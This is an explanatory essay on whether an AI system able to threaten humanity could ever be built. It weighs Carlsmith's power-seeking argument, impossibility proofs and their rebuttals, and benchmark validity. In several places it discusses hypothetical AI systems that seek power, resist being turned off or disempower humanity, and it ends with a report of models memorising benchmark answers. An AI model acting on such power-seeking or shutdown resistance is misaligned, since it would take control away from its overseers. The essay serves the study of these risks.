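# Might it be impossible to build an AI system that could threaten humanity?

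## What does the sceptical argument claim?

Some sceptics doubt that anyone will ever be able to build a threatening system, meaning an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a group of them, that could kill or permanently disempower humanity if it acted against human interests. Some researchers believe that future AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future, and most of their arguments assume that someone will eventually be able to build a threatening system. The sceptics' doubt is about what machines can do, so it would apply even if every machine were hostile.

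### Some terms

Much of the current debate is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. They feed it text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. Further training rewards some kinds of answer and penalises others, until the model follows instructions, works through problems in steps and uses tools such as a search engine. Developers don't program these abilities line by line, and the resulting skills and gaps can surprise people, according to *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

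An AI agent is a model that pursues an assigned goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot can describe how to organise a conference, while an agent built on the same model would look for venues, write to them, track the budget and change the plan if a booking fell through.

Developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, so they need tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. A narrow system is competent at one task or a limited family of tasks, like a chess program that can beat the world champion but can do nothing else. A system with general capability is competent at most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones, without being rebuilt for each. A high benchmark score does not show which kind of system a model is, because the model may have mastered only the sort of task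 in the benchmark.

### An argument in six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith broke one common case for concern into six premises. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and set the deadline at 2070 to remind readers that they or their children should live to see the answer. The premises concern what he calls APS systems, named after three properties.

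The first property is advanced capability, which means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means that the system uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness, which means that those models represent reasonably accurately what would happen if the system gained and kept power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

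Some older programs show that a system can have one of these properties without another. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as a planner on Carlsmith's definition, but its models cover nothing beyond the board, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model like GPT-3 (released in 2020) may write an excellent business plan on request, but that alone does not make it a planner, because it could do so without choosing its words to achieve an objective.

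Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability does not require "human-level AI" or superintelligence, and many smaller systems can meet it jointly. He admits that it includes some systems that would not be very threatening, so the argument's later premises have to show that an APS system would be a threat.

The table gives his estimate for each premise, assuming all the premises above it are true. Each running product multiplies the estimates up to that point. The last column repeats the calculation with 10% in place of his first estimate.

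| Premise (by 2070) | Estimate | Running product | With the first estimate at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 10% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 8% |
| It will be much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 3.2% |
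| Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways (say, over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| This will grow to the point of permanently disempowering roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 0.83% |
| The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.79% |

The sceptic about possibility disputes the top row, which is one of the rows that Carlsmith argues for least. He says he will spend little time on it, and he bases his 65% on forecasts of AI progress and on expert opinion. He can imagine going somewhat lower, but a figure under 10% or so strikes him as "weirdly confident". Lowering the row to 10%, about as far as he thinks a reasonable sceptic might go, reduces the total from about 5% to about 0.8%. To bring the total to zero, the sceptic would have to be certain that no such system is coming.

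Carlsmith later raised his total, adding a note in May 2022 that put it above 10%. Greater confidence that APS systems are possible cannot explain the whole increase, because raising his first estimate to 100% and leaving the other five unchanged gives a total of only 7.9%.

These figures are estimates, not measurements. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also points out that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, which makes the product a lower bound on the probability he is estimating, and that people who multiply many uncertain steps may get a number that is too low. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine such odds. Still, because the probabilities are multiplied, the total is directly proportional to the probability given to the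 first premise.

### Five claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI could never threaten humanity may mean any of five things: that general machine intelligence is impossible, that present methods will not reach it, that it is far off, that it will not take the form of an agent, or that it would not be powerful enough. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the other four, and evidence for one often does not support another.

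The claim that general machine intelligence is impossible means that no method and no amount of time will produce it. A claim that strong needs an argument from mathematics or from the nature of minds and brains, and critics have to answer it by finding a faulty step or by building such a machine. The failures of today's products lend it little support, because a technology that was possible but immature would fail too. To rule out a threat to humanity, the argument must also cover more than general intelligence. In the survey *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that the case for catastrophic risk requires either systems that are extremely good at tasks useful for gaining power, a condition they call supercapability, or a very large number of capable copies working together. It does not require a unified general intelligence,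 consciousness or humanlike beliefs. A proof that no machine will ever think as people do would therefore not rule out a collection of programs that hack, persuade and design weapons better than any human.

Risk researchers usually respond to the claim of impossibility by citing the brain, a physical organ that runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Carlsmith sees no reason to think that such an organ's abilities are near any hard limit. The argument is a decent reason to think that more capable machines could exist, but his premise also requires that engineers can find a design for one and pay to build it, which the argument doesn't show.

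A sceptic about present methods makes a smaller claim. She may think that ever larger language models will never amount to general intelligence but still expect some other technique to succeed. Experiments can test her claim by checking whether the models acquire abilities that critics say they cannot. 80,000 Hours give the example of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who claimed in 2022 that such models would never be able to tell what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table, because no text explains it. They report that GPT-4 now answers such questions easily. This one failed prediction counts against LeCun's reason for the general claim but does not refute the claim itself. Performance on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence than performance on familiar ones, and so is how consistently a system succeeds when a task is repeated or slightly changed. Carlsmith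 warns that talk of general and narrow AI too easily confuses the ability to learn a task with the ability to perform it. A model might perform a thousand tasks because its developers trained it on all of them, but be poor at learning a new one.

The claim that such systems are far off is about the speed of progress. Relevant trends include how fast benchmark scores rise, how the cost of computing changes, and how the time horizon grows, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The prospect of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate progress by doing AI research, is also relevant. The writer Kevin Kelly tries to defend a version of the claim without using trends. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports his argument that intelligence has no proper definition or metric, so it cannot increase exponentially,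 and we therefore have plenty of time. This conclusion does not follow, because if nobody can measure intelligence, nobody can show that it is growing slowly either.

Because the deadline in Carlsmith's premise is 2070, somebody who expects APS systems in 2120 must give the premise a very low probability, just as somebody who thinks them impossible would. With a late enough deadline, the two would give very different probabilities. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections, Roman Yampolskiy (2021) replies to the argument that these systems are far off by saying that safety measures may take even longer to develop than the systems themselves. His reply concedes the sceptic's dates and concerns when to start work on safety.

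One sceptical claim is that advanced AI will be highly capable but will not be an agent that plans. On this view, future systems will resemble very good tools. They will translate, classify proteins and answer questions, and people will decide what to do with the answers. The relevant evidence is what developers build and sell, and what training produces without anyone intending it. Intelligence tests provide little evidence about either. The stronger version of the claim is that machines cannot plan in pursuit of objectives, which would make APS systems impossible and the first premise false. The weaker version is that they can, but nobody has much reason to make them do it. This leaves the first premise intact but weakens the premise about incentives. Carlsmith gives the weaker version some credit. He assigns a 20% probability to there being no strong incentive, mainly because the combination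 of agentic planning and strategic awareness might not be that useful or necessary for many tasks. Those tasks might instead be done by collections of specialised systems, for example, or by neural networks that lack that combination.

The final claim is that even a very intelligent system would not be powerful enough to threaten humanity. Capability is what a system can do in a given setting, while power is its ability to change the world against opposition. Benchmarks lack opponents who adapt, so judging the gap between capability and power requires looking at how defenders respond to attacks, how long it takes to run physical experiments and build factories, and what people have achieved in the past by being cleverer than their rivals. Strictly, this doubt concerns the fifth premise, that power-seeking would grow until it disempowered humanity, since an APS system might exist and still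 lose. It still belongs with doubts about possibility, because a system that is bound to lose does not threaten humanity.

All five differ from the claim that a capable system would not seek power. That claim is about motive, and someone can accept it while believing that a threatening system will exist by next year. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, for example, argues that neither informal arguments nor mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish that artificial agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He leaves technological challenges to the first premise to others, such as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. The two claims also get confused in replies to sceptics. Yampolskiy holds that the deliberate design of a malevolent AI is the strongest argument against scepticism, since nothing could be done about someone who set out to build a dangerous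 system. This answers people who trust machines to be good-natured, but not those who think such a machine cannot be built by anyone.

### Where the doubt sits in the wider debate

Many critics of the case for AI risk do not dispute its first premise, that people build superhuman AI systems. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) collected gaps in the argument for existential risk ("x-risk") for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. She asks whether, if people build such systems, they would be goal-directed, whether their goals would be bad, and whether they could overpower humanity. Her doubts about goal-direction are close to the claim that advanced AI will not be an agent. She imagines software that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without trying to rearrange the universe for Walmart's sake. On power, she observes that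 the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

80,000 Hours list ten objections to working on the problem, and only one is specifically that people may never build AIs smarter than humans. Another is that advanced systems will be mere tools. Doubt about present methods appears under the objection that future systems will be so different that today's safety research will be useless. Yampolskiy sorts objections in much the same way. He classes "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "AI Can be Just a Tool" as technical objections, and "Too Far" and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) as objections about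 priorities. 80,000 Hours and Yampolskiy both treat doubts about how far off advanced AI is, and whether current methods can lead to it, largely as advice on how to spend research money. These doubts are also reasons to assign the first premise a lower probability, and a sceptic who raises them for that reason deserves an answer on that point.

80,000 Hours answers the objection that machines will not surpass humans with three points: AI systems can absorb far more information than a person, run faster, work without tiring and coordinate with millions of copies of themselves; they already show extraordinary ability in chess, weather prediction and protein folding; and companies have enormous incentives to go further. The incentives make it likely that people will keep trying, but do not show that they will succeed. A sceptic can accept the existing achievements, since they come from narrow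 systems. Speed and copying would multiply whatever abilities a system has, but the sceptic questions whether those will include general ones.

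## Has general machine intelligence been proved impossible?

A proof that no machine can have general abilities would show that the sceptic is right, however large the incentives and however fast the hardware. Mathematicians sometimes prove that a kind of machine is impossible. In 1936, for example, Alan Turing proved that no program, present or future, can tell for every program and every input whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used it to predict the second program's own behaviour and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith claim that mathematics also rules out general machine intelligence, and a group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly produce it by machine learning.

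### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith made their case against AGI in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), and later answered objections in a paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They point out that a computer can only execute algorithms, and that an algorithm implements a mathematical model. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. They conclude in the paper that no program can reproduce the behaviour of a human mind, and that AGI is impossible and not merely distant.

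They use "complex" for a system that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They contrast this with a logic system, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, however many parts it has. They argue that faster computers would not help, because there would still be no adequate model for them to run. In their view, training a neural network would not help either, because the trained network is also a model, produced by an optimisation procedure instead of a person.

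The formal part of the case concerns ergodicity. A system is ergodic if its possible states cannot be split into separate regions that it never moves between. More exactly, any set of states that the system neither enters nor leaves must have probability 0 or 1. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system, the average over time in a single history equals the average over all possible states. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over a long enough time, every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so one molecule's history is representative of them all. The system stops being ergodic if the bottle is heated or shaken.

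In a non-ergodic system the two averages differ, or the average over time never settles down. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an illustration from Ole Peters, who works on ergodicity in economics. A gambler repeatedly tosses a fair coin that multiplies her wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average growth factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, which suggests growth of 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if she wins as often as she loses, her wealth falls by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

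If she starts with $100 and tosses twice, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, although three of the four leave her poorer. After 100 tosses, the average over all possible gamblers is about $13,000, while a gambler with 50 heads and 50 tails has about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky gamblers account for the difference, so an ordinary gambler can learn almost nothing about her own future from the average.

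Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning has a similar problem. Developers estimate how often a model will make errors in use by testing it on a sample of data. The estimate is sound only if the data in use come from the same distribution as the sample, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up equally often. But human life keeps producing situations that no earlier sample contained, so a model with a tiny error rate in testing may still do badly in use.

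This describes a real difficulty fairly, but it is far from an impossibility proof. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet anyone can model it with a coin and two numbers and calculate the odds of every outcome. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. Their argument then depends on the lack of patterns, which does not follow from the definition of ergodicity. Human behaviour also has patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that large language models capture mostly correct syntax. Finally, a method can succeed without a guarantee that it will. Many doctors who trained in one country do well in another, for example, though no statistical theory guarantees it.

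### Can physics show that a brain is computable?

Their opponents often appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error, however small, some neural network with a single hidden layer approximates the function to within that margin everywhere in the region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, a large enough network could represent it.

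Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training on finite data would find it. They are right, so the theorem doesn't prove that AGI is achievable. They also object that the theorem applies only to a fixed function on a bounded domain, while human situations are open and shifting. This objection is weaker. A person's answer to the same remark depends on the conversation before it, but that conversation can be part of the function's input.

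A deeper argument, which starts from physics, is a more formal version of the appeal to the brain that risk researchers usually make. Turing and Alonzo Church proposed that a simple idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch made a much bolder proposal, known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. For quantum systems, the computer would have to be a quantum computer.

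The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so if the principle is true, a universal quantum computer could in principle simulate a brain as closely as anyone liked.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. That is true, but a proof that AGI is impossible needs the conjecture to be false or irrelevant, not just unproven. Their main reply is that it is irrelevant because nobody can come to know the dynamics of a complex system, even if they would be computable once known. To use the formula for a human brain, one would need the Hamiltonian and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

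This is convincing as a point about engineering, since nobody is going to measure a brain particle by particle. But it replaces a claim about mathematics with one about measurement, and it leaves open whether anyone needs so much detail. The physicist Frank Wilczek gives the example of a balloonist, who does not track the atoms of gas in the balloon because most of that information is useless for flying. A useful description of thinking might likewise leave out most of what the brain's particles do.

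Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, since it would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system. But each person also lives through only one history, and people don't have to forecast the world to count as intelligent. If a simulated brain responded to events as well as the original does, it would have the original's abilities, regardless of what it failed to predict.

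### Must a builder model the brain at all?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, reviewed the first edition of the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). He found that its argument assumes the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. In his terms, one system emulates another if it produces the same behaviour by the same internal procedure, and simulates it if it produces the same behaviour by any procedure. He says most AI researchers want simulation. He compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

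Evolution is a strong counterexample to the premise. It produced human brains without a mathematical model of a brain or of the environment in which brains would have to work. Organisms varied, and those that did better left more descendants. Similarly, developers can train a neural network without a theory of how the finished network does its task. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution made organisms, not computer programs, and that it had billions of years and a whole planet to work with. Evolution shows that intelligence can arise without an adequate model of it, though not that a computer can do what a brain does. Their argument therefore needs some other reason why training must fail.

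Their other reason is that the world keeps changing, but humans live in the same changing world. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. As strict materialists, they must attribute this ability to something physical, but they do not identify the physical feature that allows brains to have it and prevents computers from having it. "Without any preparation" is also an exaggeration. A newborn can cope with very little, and an adult who handles an unfamiliar situation well has had decades of learning, in addition to whatever evolution built in.

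People also manage with partial and inaccurate models. Rapaport draws on the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model must leave things out, and that a thinker who tried to take in everything would be unable to act. Landgrebe and Smith set a higher standard for machines. They say in their book that inexact predictions are insufficient for an AGI that is to replace humans at complex tasks in natural environments, and that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which human drivers have never offered. Their examples of what goes wrong with inadequate models include failing to understand a pun and answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question, but Rapaport observes that people do both.

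Landgrebe and Smith argue in the book that approximations will not do because the results of an approximate model of a complex system deviate exponentially from reality. Weather forecasts go wrong in this way, as a small error today becomes a large one next week. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to act on a long forecast without looking again. But a driver can watch the road and continually correct her course without knowing where every car will be in an hour, and a machine with sensors can do the same.

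The book contains no proof like Turing's. Rapaport distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems from the claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, but their evidence supports only the first. They liken AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but such a machine would break well-established laws of physics, while no known law forbids AGI. To show that no new mathematics will help, they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, which are not proofs. Stefan Thurner and his co-authors, whose textbook on complex systems they also cite, reject the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and describe them as "algorithmic".

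Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction. They expect machines to fail on sequences of tokens (the small pieces into which a language model divides text) that are absent from their training material. Read literally, this is already false, because almost any prompt a few paragraphs long is a sequence that nobody has written before, and models answer such prompts all the time. They presumably mean unfamiliar kinds of problems. How well machines generalise to those has to be settled by experiment and not by the definition of ergodicity. Landgrebe and Smith argue that leaked answers and faulty tests have inflated benchmark scores so far, but they accept that bad benchmarks do not show AGI to be impossible.

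### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more limited and much more precise claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept, for the sake of argument, that human cognition is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore have it in principle, but they deny that anyone can build such a machine in practice through machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free, unbiased data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method that exists or ever will. They reason that if she cannot succeed, real engineers with worse data cannot either.

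Ingenia's task is called AI-by-Learning. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, and each sample pairs a situation with something that a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit K, whose responses are human-like in the following sense:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

In this formula, s is a situation, B is the set of all available behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. The number n measures how complex the situations are. The margin ε(n) must be non-negligible, meaning that it may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability that is non-negligible in the same sense.

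The standard is very low. If a person might do any of 10 things out of 100, a program that picks at random will choose a human-like one 10% of the time, and Ingenia needs a program that does slightly better. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this is intractable, meaning that the time it takes becomes unmanageable as situations grow more complex. If n measures a situation's complexity, a tractable method might need n² steps, which is 10,000 when n is 100. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰, more than any computer could complete.

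More exactly, they claim that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it. Whether one exists is the P versus NP problem.

They argue by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve one problem quickly could also solve another that researchers already know to be hard. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples, each pairing a string of 0s and 1s with one more bit, and is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts that last bit perfectly or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true.

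Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. The solver could give her the strings as "situations" and the single bits as "behaviours". If a perfect short program exists, her method should find a program that beats chance, which the solver can check on fresh samples. If it keeps failing to beat chance, the solver concludes that no perfect short program exists. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, AI-by-Learning must be too. The group call this result the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that claims that AGI is inevitable are false.

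### Does the theorem apply to human data?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) of the University of Toronto argues that the proof changes the meaning of D partway through. D begins as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it becomes any distribution from which a fast program can draw samples. A method that learns from human behaviour might be useless on the artificial strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, and so would not help the solver. The reduction works only if Ingenia's method has to learn from every such distribution. That method would be far more powerful than she needs, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples.

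He shows the problem by replacing human behaviour, which the proof calls "AGI", with image recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. No step of the mathematics would change, so the proof would also show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs. Neural networks have done so since 2012. A similar substitution would rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which is trivial. The proof therefore cannot show that human behaviour is unlearnable, because it applies equally well to tasks that machines have already learned.

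The results about NP-hard problems concern the worst case, but particular cases may be easy because of their structure. For example, certain neural networks learn readily from photographs because they suit the structure of photographs. Human behaviour is also highly structured. People speak in grammatical sentences and move chess pieces according to the rules. Whether this structure makes human behaviour learnable is an open question that the proof does not address.

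Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a full reply. Guerzhoy finds a partial defence in their paper and in a post by van Rooij, which is that the distribution D is not wholly arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to sample from it. He answers that this restriction excludes far too few distributions. For example, it allows those in which a cryptographic function scrambles the behaviour so thoroughly that nobody could learn the pattern, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that.

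A defender could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble data. But people usually need pen and paper to do this, and if the data included their intermediate steps, learning might become much easier. Human-level AI by machine learning may still be infeasible, but Guerzhoy says only that nobody has shown that it is.

Some people dismiss results of this kind more quickly. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* says complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI or humans can do, because its results mainly concern fully general solutions. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* gives everyday examples, such as planning a holiday, where people put in some effort and then accept a good-enough answer. According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances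 already provide most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbreakable. The point about good-enough answers does not refute the Ingenia theorem, which requires the learner to do only slightly better than chance. Guerzhoy's objection does refute it, because it concerns which data the learner has to handle.

Guerzhoy (2026) has since argued from evolution, in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, that if no physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human-level language is intractable for any process. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from samples of behaviour, and evolution had no samples of human behaviour to learn from.

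### The argument from Gödel's theorem

An older argument comes from the philosopher John Lucas, who published it in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who developed it in two books. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) counts it among the serious challenges to the idea that the mind is a computer. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, although a machine following the rules cannot prove it, so the mathematician's mind is not such a machine. The standard reply is that she can see this only if she knows that the rules are consistent. Gödel's theorem shows only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and the machine can prove that too. If the rules are complicated enough to describe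 her own mind, she cannot be sure that they are consistent, and people's beliefs are often inconsistent.

### Would a proof about minds rule out a threat?

Even if one of these proofs were sound, it would not by itself rule out catastrophic risk. The Ingenia theorem is about programs that respond as people do, but Bales and colleagues pointed out that the case for catastrophic risk does not require humanlike beliefs or a single general mind. Developers can reward a model for succeeding at a task without giving it any human behaviour to imitate. Someone could rewrite the theorem with successful actions in place of human ones, but they would then have to show that real tasks such as hacking are among the hard cases. Guerzhoy found the same gap in the original theorem.

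Landgrebe and Smith's book is about AGI, and Rapaport notes that it is not an argument against narrow systems. In the discussion of *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, one person who doubts that AGI is near calls the question of human-like cognition "to a large extent orthogonal" to when machines will be able to destroy us, and adds that they already can. This sceptic is right to separate the two questions, though the claim that machines can already destroy us would need its own evidence.

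One part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns competence as well as likeness to humans. They say that machines will never act well in open-ended environments. A struggle against humanity would be one, because people would respond in ways that no training data contained. If machines were helpless in every new situation, they would probably lose. But humans do not handle novelty perfectly either, and a machine would only have to handle it well enough to win. Rapaport remarks that an AGI which missed puns and misjudged emergencies might still "rule the world".

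## Do test scores show that narrow systems are becoming general?

No proof settles whether machines can cope with unfamiliar problems, so people have to test them. Scores on many tests have risen quickly, and AI companies often present a new record as progress towards general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. A sceptic can accept the scores and still reject this conclusion, because a program may do well on many separate tasks without being generally capable.

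### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, accused the field of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that every improvement in a program, however trivial, is a step along a continuous path to AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon, when climbing brings the monkey slightly closer but can never get it there.

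The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found the same assumption in claims about the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and the language model GPT-3. She describes three more fallacies. People assume that what is easy for them is easy for a machine, but computers reached adult level at board games long before anyone could give them a one-year-old's perception and movement (Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec). People also use words like "read" and "understand" to describe programs, then forget that the programs may not be doing either. Finally, they assume that intelligence is entirely in the brain, so a computer could have it without a body or emotions.

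Past predictions give these warnings some weight. In 1960, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon declared that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But pointing out the first-step fallacy does not show that progress will stop short of general intelligence. Moravec's paradox also weakens the sceptic's case, because if people are bad judges of what is hard for machines, they are bad judges of which tasks will stay out of reach. Mitchell counted carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and ChatGPT, which has no body, appeared the following year.

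### How much work does a new task take?

Deep Blue was a poor first step because hardly anything in it helped anyone build a program for another task. One way to tell whether later systems are different is to look at how much work people must do before a computer can take on a new task. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe progress in AI methods as a ladder of generality. Each rung rests on those below it and reduces the effort a programmer must put into a new task. Programmers once had to devise the logic for every task. Machine learning let them collect examples instead, and large language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation program.

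Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods are becoming more general, but they doubt that this trend will lead to a system that can do everything without further development. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. But this process took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. In many other jobs, much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down where a model could learn it.

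This is a good reason to expect slow progress in some kinds of work, but part of the delay comes from people's refusal to accept accidents, and a system that was attacking people would not have to drive safely. It would still have to learn from real attempts, and its failures might give it away. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with how AI affects society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their thesis as a claim about the long chain of causes between a gain in capability and its social effects, and they apply it even to AI systems that improve themselves. Someone could accept all of this and still expect a general system to exist.

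### How a test can mislead

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people who take the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals remarkably little about its ability to practise law. The exam emphasises recalling and applying memorised information, which language models are very good at. It is a more useful test of people, because a person who has learned that much law can usually also talk to a client and notice when a document is missing. A model that passes may lack those other abilities.

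A system can also reach the right answers by a shortcut. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help to a doctor who has yet to spot the disease. Mitchell reports that many language tests allow shortcuts too. By 2021, machines had beaten the human scores on several of these tests, and headlines said that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

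OpenAI found different faults in a test that it had helped to create. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. The model sees a description of the problem and the existing code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI chose the 500 in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of those problems had serious faults. In one, the tests rejected any fix that lacked a function named "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention. In another, the tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

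The auditors picked problems that had been difficult for a model, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If those were unsolvable and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had already scored 80.9%.

Faults like these make models look worse than they are, but contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test problems or their answers, makes them look better. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models for memorized details of the benchmark. Given only a problem's identification code, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had a new parameter, which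 the hidden tests required but the description did not.

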